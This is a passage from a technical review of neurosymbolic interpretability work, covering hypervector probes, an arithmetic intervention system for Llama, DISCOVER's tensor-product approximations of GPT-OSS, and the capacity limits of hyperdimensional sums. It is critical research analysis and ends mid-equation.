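Some errors come from the encoder. *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025), a master's thesis on the same system, reports that the encoder misreads 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits, and a single wrong digit usually makes the answer wrong. The low score on "square, then modulo" is harder to explain. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that one intervention may not be enough to steer a two-step calculation.

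Later results make that explanation less likely. Dhanraj replaced the linear encoder with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the tokens, and moved the intervention to layer 2. The decoder kept the same design and still intervened only once, but the score on this task was 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, also reached 83.0% with the original linear method.

A harder test of the transformer encoder used several wordings for each kind of question and only 1,000 training examples. The transformer encoder averaged 93.1% over ten tasks, compared with 53.6% for the linear encoder and 30.7% for Llama alone. The test sets seem to have been small, since scores such as 8.3% and 7.7% correspond to one correct answer out of 12 and 13. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) also tests four- and six-digit numbers and reports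 that the transformer encoder performs much better than the linear one as the input gets longer.

### Effects on other tasks

The threshold of 0.8 is meant to protect the model's other abilities. If no problem type reaches it, the system doesn't change the hidden state. Llama's own weights never change either, so its answer is then the same as it would be without the system.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith tested this with addition and integer division, which they left out of training. The system scored 98.2% on addition and 97.4% on division, while Llama alone scored 100% and 95.2%. These differences are small, but the scores should be identical if both runs used the same questions and the system never intervened, so it probably intervened on a few. In one of Dhanraj's examples, a division question has a similarity of 0.57 to modulo, which is below the threshold but far above the values for unrelated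 types.

LoRA scored much lower here, with 46.5% on addition and 72.0% on division, because it was always switched on. The same threshold could have switched it off, so this advantage doesn't depend on representing the numbers as hypervectors.

The system with the transformer encoder scored 66.7% on division, compared with 52.8% for Llama alone. It has no function for division and is supposed to leave such questions to Llama, so the improvement is unexplained, though Dhanraj calls it effective generalisation to new problem types.

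Dhanraj also tried questions from seven other subjects, including philosophy, history and art, and none reached the threshold. This is good evidence that the system doesn't intervene in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a calculation in the middle of a longer text, where intervening would be useful. Dhanraj and Eliasmith list their fixed question format as a limitation.

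### The Hyperdimensional Probe

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from a network's hidden states. Bronzini and colleagues trained theirs to predict hypervectors. Their codebook has 2,996 concepts, which are all the words and numbers in a collection of analogies, and each concept has a random bipolar vector with 4,096 components. The analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" becomes

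y = sign(denmark⊗krone + mexico⊗peso),

where binding is component-wise multiplication and the sign function turns the sum back into +1s and −1s.

The language model receives the analogy without its last word. The probe's input comes from the last token's vectors in all the layers in the second half of the model. In OLMo-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, that means 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. An algorithm groups similar vectors into five clusters, and the five cluster averages are added together to give one vector of the same length. This avoids having to choose a layer and makes the probe about ten times smaller than if it took all 33 vectors as input.

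A neural network with 55 to 71 million parameters then learns to map this vector to y. It trains on 395,944 analogies, including variations such as pairs with their two words swapped. On held-out analogies for Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and correct hypervectors had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and agreed in 94% of their components.

Chance level is high. When Bronzini and colleagues scrambled the inputs, the cosine was still 0.50 and the agreement 75%. This is probably because the two bound pairs disagree in about half of their components, which therefore sum to zero. If the sign function turns every zero into −1, about three quarters of the target's components are −1, so an output of all −1s would have a cosine of about 0.50 and 75% agreement with the target.

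To extract concepts, the probe unbinds the predicted vector with words from the prompt and compares the result with the codebook. Unbinding with Mexico should leave a noisy version of peso. If the prediction were perfect, the result would have a cosine of about 0.5 with peso. The threshold for detecting a concept is lower, at 0.1, but it is unlikely to produce false detections because unrelated vectors of this length rarely have a cosine above 0.05. The probe tries several words and combinations of words and keeps the one that gives the best match with the concepts in the analogy. Those concepts include the missing word, so this selection may make the word somewhat easier to find.

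### Analogies in six models

For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They compared the probe with two other ways of reading hidden states. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to earlier layers to see which words they favour. The other method trains a sparse autoencoder and names each feature after the words it promotes. The table shows how often each method found the missing word, in per cent:

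| Model | Model's own answer | Logit lens | Sparse autoencoder, top ten features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 69.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 87.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 86.6 |

Llama 4's low score in the first column is mostly due to formatting. Its most likely next token was a space 76% of the time, and the right word was among its top five tokens in half the cases.

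The probe has the highest score for every model, but it is the only one of the three methods that trained on the correct answers. Bronzini and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary supervised probe that predicts the missing word directly, so the table can't show whether binding and bundling improve the result.

The probe found only the second pair, such as Mexico and peso, in 76% of cases, and no concepts in 12%. Averaged over Llama 4 and OLMo-2, it found no concepts in 1% of analogies like "agree is to agreement", 5% of factual ones, 35% of those about categories ("limousine is to car") and 89.5% of mathematical ones ("80 is to 160 as 98 is to").

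Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the models form poorer representations when a task needs more abstract reasoning. For mathematics, the codebook is a more likely cause of the poor results. It gives each number its own random vector, so learning to recognise 97 doesn't help with 98, and only 6% of the analogies contain numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's encoder builds numbers out of digits, so each training question helps it recognise many other numbers, and it identifies nearly all the digits correctly. It was used on a different model, but it would be surprising if Llama 4 and OLMo-2 had no usable trace of the number 98 right after reading it.

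### Question answering

The second experiment used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its codebook consisted of nouns, verbs and adjectives that a program selected using two reference databases. The hypervector for each question was a bundle of its concepts, such as name + ship + Napoleon, without binding. The mapping was much less accurate than for analogies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for scrambled inputs.

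Bronzini and colleagues then applied the probe to 10,000 questions, before and after the model wrote its answer. They measured how similar the extracted concepts were to those in the question and in the correct answer. For Llama, similarity to the question fell by 4.8% overall and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. Similarity to the correct answer didn't fall, and rose by about 3% when Llama answered incorrectly. They suggest that Llama's mistakes may come from losing information about the question rather than from missing knowledge.

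One question was what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The correct answer is solar energy and water, but Llama answered "water and heat". Before Llama answered, the probe found "try", "produce", "hydrogen", "solar" and "water". Afterwards, it also found "energy" but no longer found "try" or "hydrogen".

The evidence for this idea is thin. Answer quality had a correlation of only 0.2 with the share of question concepts left afterwards. The mapping is also noisy, so the probe may have missed concepts that were still present. The result didn't carry over to GPT-2, where similarity to the question fell by 13.7%, with no difference between right and wrong answers.

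### What each system needs in advance

| | Arithmetic system | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Ten digits, three places, two number roles, eight problem types | 2,996 words and numbers for analogies, a larger vocabulary for questions |
| Labelled data | 20,000 generated questions | 395,944 generated analogies, or over 630,000 pieces of text from SQuAD |
| Structure | Two numbers and a problem type | Two pairs, or an unordered set of concepts |
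| Problem type | Must be one of the eight | No list of types, but analogies must fit the template |
| Algorithm | One Python function per type | None |

Neither system needs hand-labeled examples, because a program can derive the hypervectors from the text. This works for arithmetic and simple templates, but for a subject such as toxic language, Bronzini and colleagues expect that experts would have to decide which concepts a sentence contains.

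Dhanraj and Eliasmith say that hypervectors allow new functions without retraining the probe. But a ninth problem type would raise the same problem as the purple shape in the first section, because the encoder has never learned to produce its vector. Bronzini and colleagues say that their probe can't extract concepts it has never encountered.

### Reading the structure or supplying it

A probe can score well because the language model represents a fact or because the probe learned that fact during its own training. Suppose the hidden state encodes only that the prompt is about Mexico and currencies. A probe trained on many examples that pair Mexico with the peso can still output "peso", even if the language model does not encode which currency Mexico uses.

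The Hyperdimensional Probe may be supplying answers it learned in training rather than reading them from the language model's states, since its test reuses the training pairs and changes only the wording. This would also explain why the probe finds the missing word far more often than the models produce it. For "king is to queen as son is to", the probe finds "daughter" in OLMo-2, although the model ranks that word 37th. Bronzini and colleagues take cases like this as a sign that the probe recovers information the output doesn't show, but the probe could equally have learned the answer in training.

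In one control on Llama 3.1 8B, feeding scrambled hidden states to the trained probe reduced its score from 89.1% to 8.0%. In another, trying to extract concepts unrelated to the prompt gave 9.9%. These controls show that the probe depends on its input and doesn't find concepts everywhere. They don't rule out that it memorised every currency, because such a probe would still have to read "Mexico" from the hidden state and would also score low on both controls.

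Bronzini and colleagues also argue that predicting a hypervector is less direct than predicting the concept, which should reduce the risk. This seems doubtful, since a network can memorise the vector for mexico⊗peso just as it can memorise a label. They acknowledge that they can't measure how well their precautions work. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the right key in another kind of analogy, such as a language instead of a capital, which they attribute to memorised pairs. But a memorised pair of the right kind would count as a success, so memorisation could affect more than 2% of cases.

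Bronzini and colleagues don't report two further tests of the probe. The first, a stricter control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, retrains the probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe could learn a random currency for each country almost as well as the real one, its original score would be weak evidence about the language model. The second keeps some pairs out of training and tests the probe on them. The probe might do badly on these pairs even if the language model encodes them, just as NVSA's vision network, which used the same kind of code, failed on new combinations.

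The objection is much weaker against the arithmetic system. Two three-digit numbers can form a million ordered pairs, so 20,000 training questions cover very few of the possible problems, and a linear encoder can't do much calculation. Dhanraj argues that the hidden state must therefore already contain the two numbers and the problem type in separable form. This seems right for questions in the trained format.

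Recovering this information as a hypervector doesn't show that the model uses it in the same form, or uses it well. Llama alone gets only 1.1% of the multiplications right, although both numbers can be read from its state. Writing the answer back into the model doesn't show this either, because the decoder has been trained to make the model say the right number and could succeed by adding a signal that later layers pass straight to the output. A better test would change one digit in the hypervector, decode it without that training, and check whether the model answers the altered question. DISCOVER runs interventions of this kind on tensor product representations.

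Bronzini and colleagues come closest to the reverse translation in a preliminary experiment with a version of the probe that can also write to the hidden states. They trained it to represent the language of a sentence, then removed one language's direction from the hidden states and added another's. The model switched to the intended language between 20% and 96% of the time, depending on the language pair. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the output, but the experiment changed only one concept at a time and didn't use binding. The change wasn't very selective either. In their example, a French sentence about a place in Utah led to Spanish text about a village on the Costa del Sol.

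## Approximating a trained network with tensor products

Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained a translator to turn a language model's states into structures that they had designed. By contrast, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that such states already have this kind of structure, in roughly the form that Smolensky proposed in 1990. To support this view, they use a method called DISCOVER to try to replace a network's vectors with sums of tensor products.

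Neural networks, which compute with vectors, now lead in language, mathematics and code, which researchers traditionally modelled with symbols. To explain this, McCoy and colleagues propose that networks lack explicit symbols but develop implicit ones in training. Their view falls between two older positions. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of intelligence, except as a rough description. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave symbolically only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues prefer what Smolensky called limitivism in 1988, the view that networks approach a symbol system in some limit but only approximate one in practice.

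They don't specify the limit, which could involve more training, larger networks or less noise. The measurements therefore matter more than the label, because almost any imperfect match would fit the view in this form, making it hard to refute.

### Fitting the list 3, 6, 7

*Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (McCoy, 2025), a set of talk slides, presents a network that reads the numbers 3, 6, 7 and writes "three six seven". An encoder turns the list into a single vector E, and a decoder turns E into words. E must therefore contain the numbers and their order, but nobody specified how the network should store them.

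DISCOVER tests a guess about this. Suppose the fillers are the numbers and the roles are their positions. Then E should be close to

W(f₃r₁ᵀ + f₆r₂ᵀ + f₇r₃ᵀ) + b,

where f₃ is the vector for the number 3 and r₁ is the vector for first place. The matrix W and the fixed vector b convert the table of products into a vector of the same length as E. They also allow for the possibility that the network stores the same structure in a rotated or stretched form.

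Here is the sum for some small made-up vectors. The fillers are f₃ = (1, 2), f₆ = (2, −1) and f₇ = (0, 1), and the roles are r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (1, 1, 0) and r₃ = (0, 1, 1):

| | Top row of the matrix | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in first place | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 6 in second place | 2, 2, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| 7 in third place | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The unbinding vector for third place is (0, 0, 1), because its dot product with r₃ is 1 and its dot product with each of the other two roles is 0. Multiplying the sum by this vector gives (0, 1), the vector for 7. Multiplying the sum by the unbinding vector for second place, (0, 1, −1), gives (2, −1), the vector for 6.

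In a real fit, gradient descent adjusts the fillers, the roles, W and b to bring the formula as close as possible to E over thousands of lists. The analyst then removes the encoder and feeds the formula's output to the original decoder, without further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of new lists for which the decoder produces the whole output correctly.

The analyst has to choose the roles in advance. For this list, the main options are:

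| Role scheme | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third |
| Right-to-left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first, third from last | second, second from last | third, last |
| Neighbours | between start and 6 | between 3 and 7 | between 6 and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present |

A wrong choice of roles can fit a network's vectors badly. With left-to-right roles, E(3, 6, 7) − E(3, 6) must equal E(5, 1, 7) − E(5, 1), because both differences represent 7 in third place. If the network's vectors clearly violate this equation, no choice of filler and role vectors can make the left-to-right scheme fit. The right-to-left scheme doesn't imply the equation, because removing the last number changes the roles of all the others.

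### Small networks that process lists

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method under another name. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. The networks processed lists of up to six digits. The table gives substitution accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
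|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse it | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Alternate between its two ends | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort it | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

The roles depend on the task. Positions counted from the left work better for copying, and positions counted from the right work better for reversing. Sorting doesn't require the original order, so a bag of words works about as well as any other scheme.

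None of the role schemes closely approximated one type of network, which read and wrote lists in both directions. The network itself got only 83% of lists right. It may have used roles that nobody tried, or no consistent structure.

In the same study, McCoy and colleagues examined four networks trained on ordinary sentences. They trained a classifier on each network's real vectors and checked how often it made the same prediction from the fitted vectors. On three of four tasks, a bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. The exception was judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On that task, predictions for the SPINN network matched 76% of the time with roles based on a sentence's tree structure and 58% with a bag of words. For the Skip-thought network, no scheme got above 37%, close to chance for a task with three answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest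 that networks learn structured representations only when their training task requires them.

The 2026 study covers four architectures, including transformers, and lists of up to six letters. With bidirectional roles, average substitution accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% in the other. Neighbour roles always did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so the number of roles alone doesn't explain the good fits.

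Those 21 roles limit what the result means for longer lists. Counting a position from both ends also fixes the length of the list, since only a list of three has an item that is second from both ends. The scheme therefore has separate roles for each length, with one for lists of one letter, two for lists of two, and so on up to six. A list of seven would need seven new roles, and the fit provides no vectors for them.

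### From lists to language models

A language model has a vector for every token in every layer, so it isn't obvious which one represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues first tried the vector for the period at the end of the sentence, in seven open models. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector, and then gave the transformer fitted vectors instead.

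For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the reconstructions were perfect. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. More surprisingly, word positions worked much better than grammatical roles for more complicated sentences, even when the transformer had to produce a parse of the sentence instead of the sentence itself.

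For these sentences, the fitted vectors even worked better than the real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, the transformer reconstructed 71% of sentences from real vectors and 96% from fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence for limitivism, since the formula seems to be a clean version of a structure that the model stores with noise. That seems plausible, but the formula is computed from the correct words and positions. It can therefore restore a word that is barely detectable in the real vector, so the 96% doesn't measure how much GPT-OSS stores.

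These tests also depend on a newly trained transformer, so they don't show that the language model itself uses the structure. For that, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS perform six tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** problems such as 7 + −6 * 3.
- **Logic:** finding the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "All gamblers are painters".
- **Code:** predicting the output of a short Python program that changes a list.
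- **Language:** three tasks, which were making a sentence passive, putting it in the present tense and turning it into a question.

They replaced the vectors in every layer for the part of the prompt that varied from problem to problem, and GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

The best role scheme was specific to each task and assumed that every token's vector encodes that token and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would be a sum of three pairs: "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb, with each role also recording that the current token is the verb. With vectors built this way, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its original accuracy was 76% in logic, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other four tasks.

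Schemes that stored only the current token did worse overall, which suggests that the model spreads information about a sentence over many tokens. A scheme based on simple word positions did nearly as well as the best scheme on the three language tasks.

The formula adds up a separate term for each token, so it has no term that depends on two numbers jointly, such as the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS still gets the right arithmetic answer from it, so the model must be able to do the multiplication later, in the vectors it computes while writing the answer. DISCOVER approximates the model's representation of the question, and McCoy and colleagues say that they aren't trying to explain how the network produces or processes it.

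### Editing one part of a representation

If a representation is a sum of role–filler pairs, an analyst should be able to change one pair without changing the others. To turn 3, 6, 7 into 3, 6, 8, the analyst subtracts W(f₇r₃ᵀ) from the network's own vector and adds W(f₈r₃ᵀ). The decoder should then output "three six eight".

Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained their arithmetic system's decoder on the correct answers, so the system had no such test. DISCOVER fits its vectors only to the network's states, so the fitting does not reward any particular answer.

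In the small networks, these edits worked almost every time. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and 90.3% had the intended effect on average. Some of the results were:

| Task | Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Replace a number | 97.8 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Code | Replace an item in a list | 99 |
| Code | Change which function the program calls | 95 |
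| Code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 95.0 |
| Present tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8 |

An edit that changes the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits that move a word are more interesting because they change only its role. Changing a word worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues edited only that word's own vectors, but moving a word worked much less well that way, so information about structure seems to be spread over later tokens.

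McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits only change a word's position in the sentence. They compared pairs of edits that both move an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the edit moves "popular" from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves "popular" from the object to a phrase about the object. The two edits would be interchangeable if only word position mattered.

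With prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the swapped edit at most 7%. But with relative clauses, the swapped edit worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS seems to use grammatical structure, but in some sentences it relies heavily on word position.

### Does a good fit show binding?

A network could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated vectors. Its states would still be sums of vectors for such pairs, but these two vectors would share no representation of "cats". McCoy and colleagues built an encoder like this, with a random vector for every pair, and DISCOVER approximated it well. High substitution accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network binds fillers to roles.

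The solution was to leave some pairs of letter and position out of the lists given to DISCOVER for fitting. For instance, these lists might never have C in third place, although they have C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula should still predict the vector for C in third place. The encoder with random vectors failed this test, while an encoder built from real tensor products passed.

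Most of the trained networks passed too. With n hidden pairs in an example, randomly assigning the leftover items to places would be right 1/n! of the time. DISCOVER did clearly better than this for all seven language models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where it scored 43% with two hidden pairs on the examples used to tune the method, compared with 50% for guessing. So there is good evidence that GPT-OSS represents the numbers in a form that can be edited, but not that it has one reusable code for a number and another for its position.

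With enough dimensions, DISCOVER can give each pair its own vector, and then it learns nothing about new pairs. A penalty on unused complexity in the filler and role vectors prevents this. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five hidden pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty can't fully explain this accuracy, because the encoder with random vectors failed even with it.

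The pairs were withheld only from DISCOVER; the networks had trained on them. This matters because networks often do badly on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations in its training data. If so, its representation can be compositional without extending to new combinations.

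### What the analyst supplies

McCoy and colleagues say that DISCOVER is not guaranteed to approximate a given network. When it succeeds, the result still depends on the roles they chose. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a parsing procedure for each task, which labels a token as, say, the adjective that modifies the object. The success of these labels shows that the model's vectors contain no more behaviourally important information than the labelled words do. The vectors may contain less, because a fit can succeed with roles that are more detailed than necessary. An earlier version, from 2020, learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues did not use it here because they wanted to study how networks store known structures.

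DISCOVER also can't identify which kind of binding a network uses, because all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the formula, given suitable fillers, roles and W. A network that used Plate's circular convolution would fit just as well as one that used full tensor products.

The inputs were narrow as well. The sentences came from small grammars, and every word in the GPT-OSS tasks was a single token. The arithmetic problems had three numbers between −9 and 9. McCoy and colleagues note that a simple program could solve all these tasks perfectly. Ordinary language also depends on idioms, context and degrees of plausibility, so a formula that works for "The spy helped the poet" may miss much of what a model stores about a newspaper article.

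### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most existing methods for studying a network's vectors assume that the network represents concepts as directions and adds them up. Xiong's lattice hypothesis makes the same assumption. A plain sum of concepts can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, so *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes tensor products as the underlying structure. The paper fits one formula to a network and then derives the other methods from that formula.

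For example, a linear probe is normally trained to predict the subject of a sentence from a hidden state h. Zhang and McCoy build one without further training. They estimate the matrix of products as T = W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, and multiply it by the unbinding vector u for the subject role. The probe's score for a word with filler vector f is f·(Tu). On sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", these probes identified the subject 89.6% of the time for the embedding model ModernBERT and 100% of the time for EmbeddingGemma. Ordinary trained probes scored 99.3% and 99.8%.

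Setting negative values of the same score to zero gives a sparse autoencoder feature for "actor as subject". Autoencoders built this way explained 92–99% of the variance in the vectors of six models. This suggests that seemingly separate features, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object", may share a part.

The formula also predicts the effect of activation patching, in which a researcher copies a vector from one run of a model into another. If the runs differ only in the subject, the two vectors should differ by

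W((f_new − f_old)r_subjectᵀ).

When Zhang and McCoy added this difference instead of copying the vector, the effects on three language models were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999. Steering similarly adds a vector to push the output in some direction. On this account, a steering vector would change which fillers are bound to which roles. They mention the connection but don't test it.

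The derivations aren't strong evidence for binding, because they would all also work if the network just added up a separate vector for each word in each role. Hidden pairs again provide better evidence. For three embedding models, the formula explained 97% of the variance on familiar pairs and 95% on sentences with at least one new pair.

### Is there anything left to add?

Hybrids may be unnecessary if ordinary training already produces roles and fillers, since an added binding layer might only duplicate them. The GPT-OSS results give this some support, because nobody built in the roles for Python lists or relative clauses.

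But GPT-OSS already did well on most of these tasks, so they can't show whether added machinery would help on tasks where the model does badly. A good representation of a problem also doesn't guarantee a good solution, as Llama's failures at multiplication show.

The results are more useful for showing where symbolic machinery could attach to the network. The fitted formula already translates in one direction, from a symbolic structure to vectors that the network can use. In principle, a program could solve part of a problem and write the result into the model as a new role–filler pair.

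Translation in the other direction is harder because DISCOVER gets the words and roles from the analyst, while a working hybrid would have to extract them from the model. Unbinding doesn't always recover them. For one small network that reversed lists, the formula could replace the encoder with almost no errors, but a probe derived from it identified the first item only 57% of the time, and a trained linear probe reached only 59%. The decoder used this information, but neither linear probe could reliably extract it. Writing to the model may also require changes in many places, because moving a word in GPT-OSS worked well only when the edit covered later tokens too.

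Researchers have also built tensor products into networks from the start, for tasks including mathematical problem-solving, summarisation and translation. In 2022, Smolensky, McCoy and others called the wider programme neurocompositional computing, which combines parts systematically, as symbols do, but works with continuous vectors. DISCOVER could help people design these networks by showing which structures networks learn without assistance and where those structures are unreliable. In arithmetic, for example, GPT-OSS doesn't seem to have learned a number code that works the same way in every position, so a designer might try to build one in.

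## Difficulties in joining learned vectors to discrete structure

Many of the systems described so far lose accuracy where vectors meet discrete concepts. The general causes are limited capacity, correlated vectors, products with unknown factors, fragile lattices and errors in translation. One construction can illustrate all of them. Give each attribute a random bipolar hypervector with D = 10,000 components, and represent each formal concept by the sum of the hypervectors in its intent. In the table of animals, the concept {sparrow, penguin} becomes

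c = wings + eggs.

To check whether a concept has the attribute m, compute the score (c·m)/D and answer yes if it is above 0.5.

No published system seems to combine formal concept lattices with hypervectors. The closest work covers parts of the idea. *Measuring the Storing Capacity of Hyperdimensional Binary Vectors* examines how many semantic features can be stored in one binary hypervector and recovered from it. *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace* (2024) encodes colours by hue, saturation and brightness, which places them in a graded space instead of a table of attributes.

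In *Vector Symbolic Sub-objects Classifiers as Manifold Analogues*, Faraone, Sutor and colleagues build a tree by repeatedly splitting a set of hypervectors into those near their average and those far from it. In a test on simulated family lines, measuring distance through the tree instead of counting differing bits reduced the average distance between ancestors and descendants by 30%. But the distance fell by 28% even when random vectors replaced the descendants, so most of the reduction comes from the way of measuring. A tree also puts each item in a single branch, whereas a lattice can place a bat under both "wings" and "mammal".

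### Capacity

Suppose a concept has k attributes, so that c = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ. The score for the first one is

(c·m₁)/D = 1 + (m₂·m₁ + … + mₖ·m₁)/D.

The 1 is the signal and the rest is crosstalk. Each of the k − 1 products, divided by D, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D. Their variances add up, so the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/D). An attribute that the concept lacks has a signal of 0 and crosstalk of √(k/D), which is almost the same. The threshold of 0.5 is halfway between the two signals:

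| Attributes in the sum | Crosstalk | Wrong answers per test | Chance that 20 answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.045 | practically none | practically 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00003% | practically 100% |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 6% | 31% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, which is nearly true for random vectors. A sum of 1,000 attributes is still usable for a single question, but not for a chain of reasoning that needs 20 correct answers.

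The standard remedy is to use more components. With 1,000 attributes, about 43,000 components would make all 20 answers right 99% of the time. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026) prove a similar rule for sums rounded back to +1s and −1s. The sufficient number of components grows in proportion to the number of stored items, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. In *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) treat reliability as depending on the number of components, the number of basic hypervectors and the number of terms in each sum.

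Comparing whole concepts requires longer hypervectors than testing single attributes. The dot product of two concepts' hypervectors, divided by their dimension D, estimates how many attributes the concepts share. If that number equals the size of one concept's intent, the other concept lies below it in the lattice. But when each hypervector is a sum of 20 attribute vectors, the dot product contains 400 pairwise products, so at D = 10,000 the noise has a standard deviation of √(400/10,000) = 0.2. For two concepts with nothing in common, rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong count about 1% of the time, while tests of single attributes almost never fail. Clarkson and colleagues prove a bound for this task in which the dimension grows with the product of the two set sizes. A program that has the list of attributes can avoid the problem by testing them one at a time.

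Rounding too often is also costly. Suppose a program starts with one hypervector, adds another, rounds the sum to +1s and −1s (choosing at random when the two cancel), adds a third, rounds again, and so on. Clarkson and colleagues prove that after r vectors, a component of the result agrees with the first vector with probability

1/2 + 1/2ʳ.

If ten vectors are added one at a time, with rounding after each addition, the result has a cosine of about 0.002 with the first vector, which is too small to detect. Adding all ten before rounding would leave a cosine of about 0.25. A program that built each concept from the one above it, rounding at every step, would lose the most general attributes first.

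Each attribute in a lattice has a most general concept that possesses it, and every concept below inherits it. A program could also save space by storing each attribute only at its most general concept and following the links upwards when it needs a concept's full intent. This keeps the sums short, but it moves part of the structure from the hypervectors into an ordinary list of links.

### Correlated attributes

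The calculation above depends on random vectors, whose small positive and negative cosines mostly cancel. Learned embeddings of similar things have large positive cosines. Suppose the vectors for "striped" and "spotted" have a cosine of 0.5, and the tiger's concept contains "striped" but not "spotted". The score for "spotted" is then

0.5 + crosstalk,

which is exactly on the threshold, so the test gives the wrong answer about half the time. More dimensions would reduce the crosstalk but leave the 0.5 unchanged. A random projection into a larger space doesn't help either, because it approximately preserves angles.

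Weak correlations can cause as much error in large sums. If an absent attribute has a cosine of 0.03 with each of 20 stored attributes, its score is 0.6 before any random noise. This crosstalk grows in proportion to k, the number of stored attributes, because the correlations have the same sign, whereas random crosstalk grows only with the square root of k.

In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing (Extended Abstract)*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing show that, for any codebook of equally long vectors, random or learned, the threshold test is always right for sets of up to s items if no two vectors have a cosine above 1/(2s) in absolute value. For sets of 20 attributes, the limit is 0.025. Even with random vectors of 10,000 components, about 60 of the 4,950 pairs in a list of 100 attributes would exceed it. Random vectors still work well because an error would require many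 cosines to add up in the same direction by chance, whereas with learned vectors this happens systematically.

Other noise reduces the same margin. In a second result, Thomas and colleagues show that the test tolerates any disturbance that changes each score by less than 0.5 − sμ, where s is the number of attributes and μ is the largest cosine. With 20 attributes, the guaranteed margin is 0.3 when μ = 0.01 and falls to zero when μ = 0.025.

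The simplest remedy is to use fixed random vectors, but this loses the similarity between attributes. Subtracting the average of all the attribute vectors removes a direction they share, but the vectors for "striped" and "spotted" may still be close.

A better remedy for a known codebook is least squares, which finds the weights that best reproduce c as a combination of all the attribute vectors together. For the tiger, the separate scores are 1 for "striped" and 0.5 for "spotted". Since the cosine is known, the program can solve

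x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.5x + y = 0.5,

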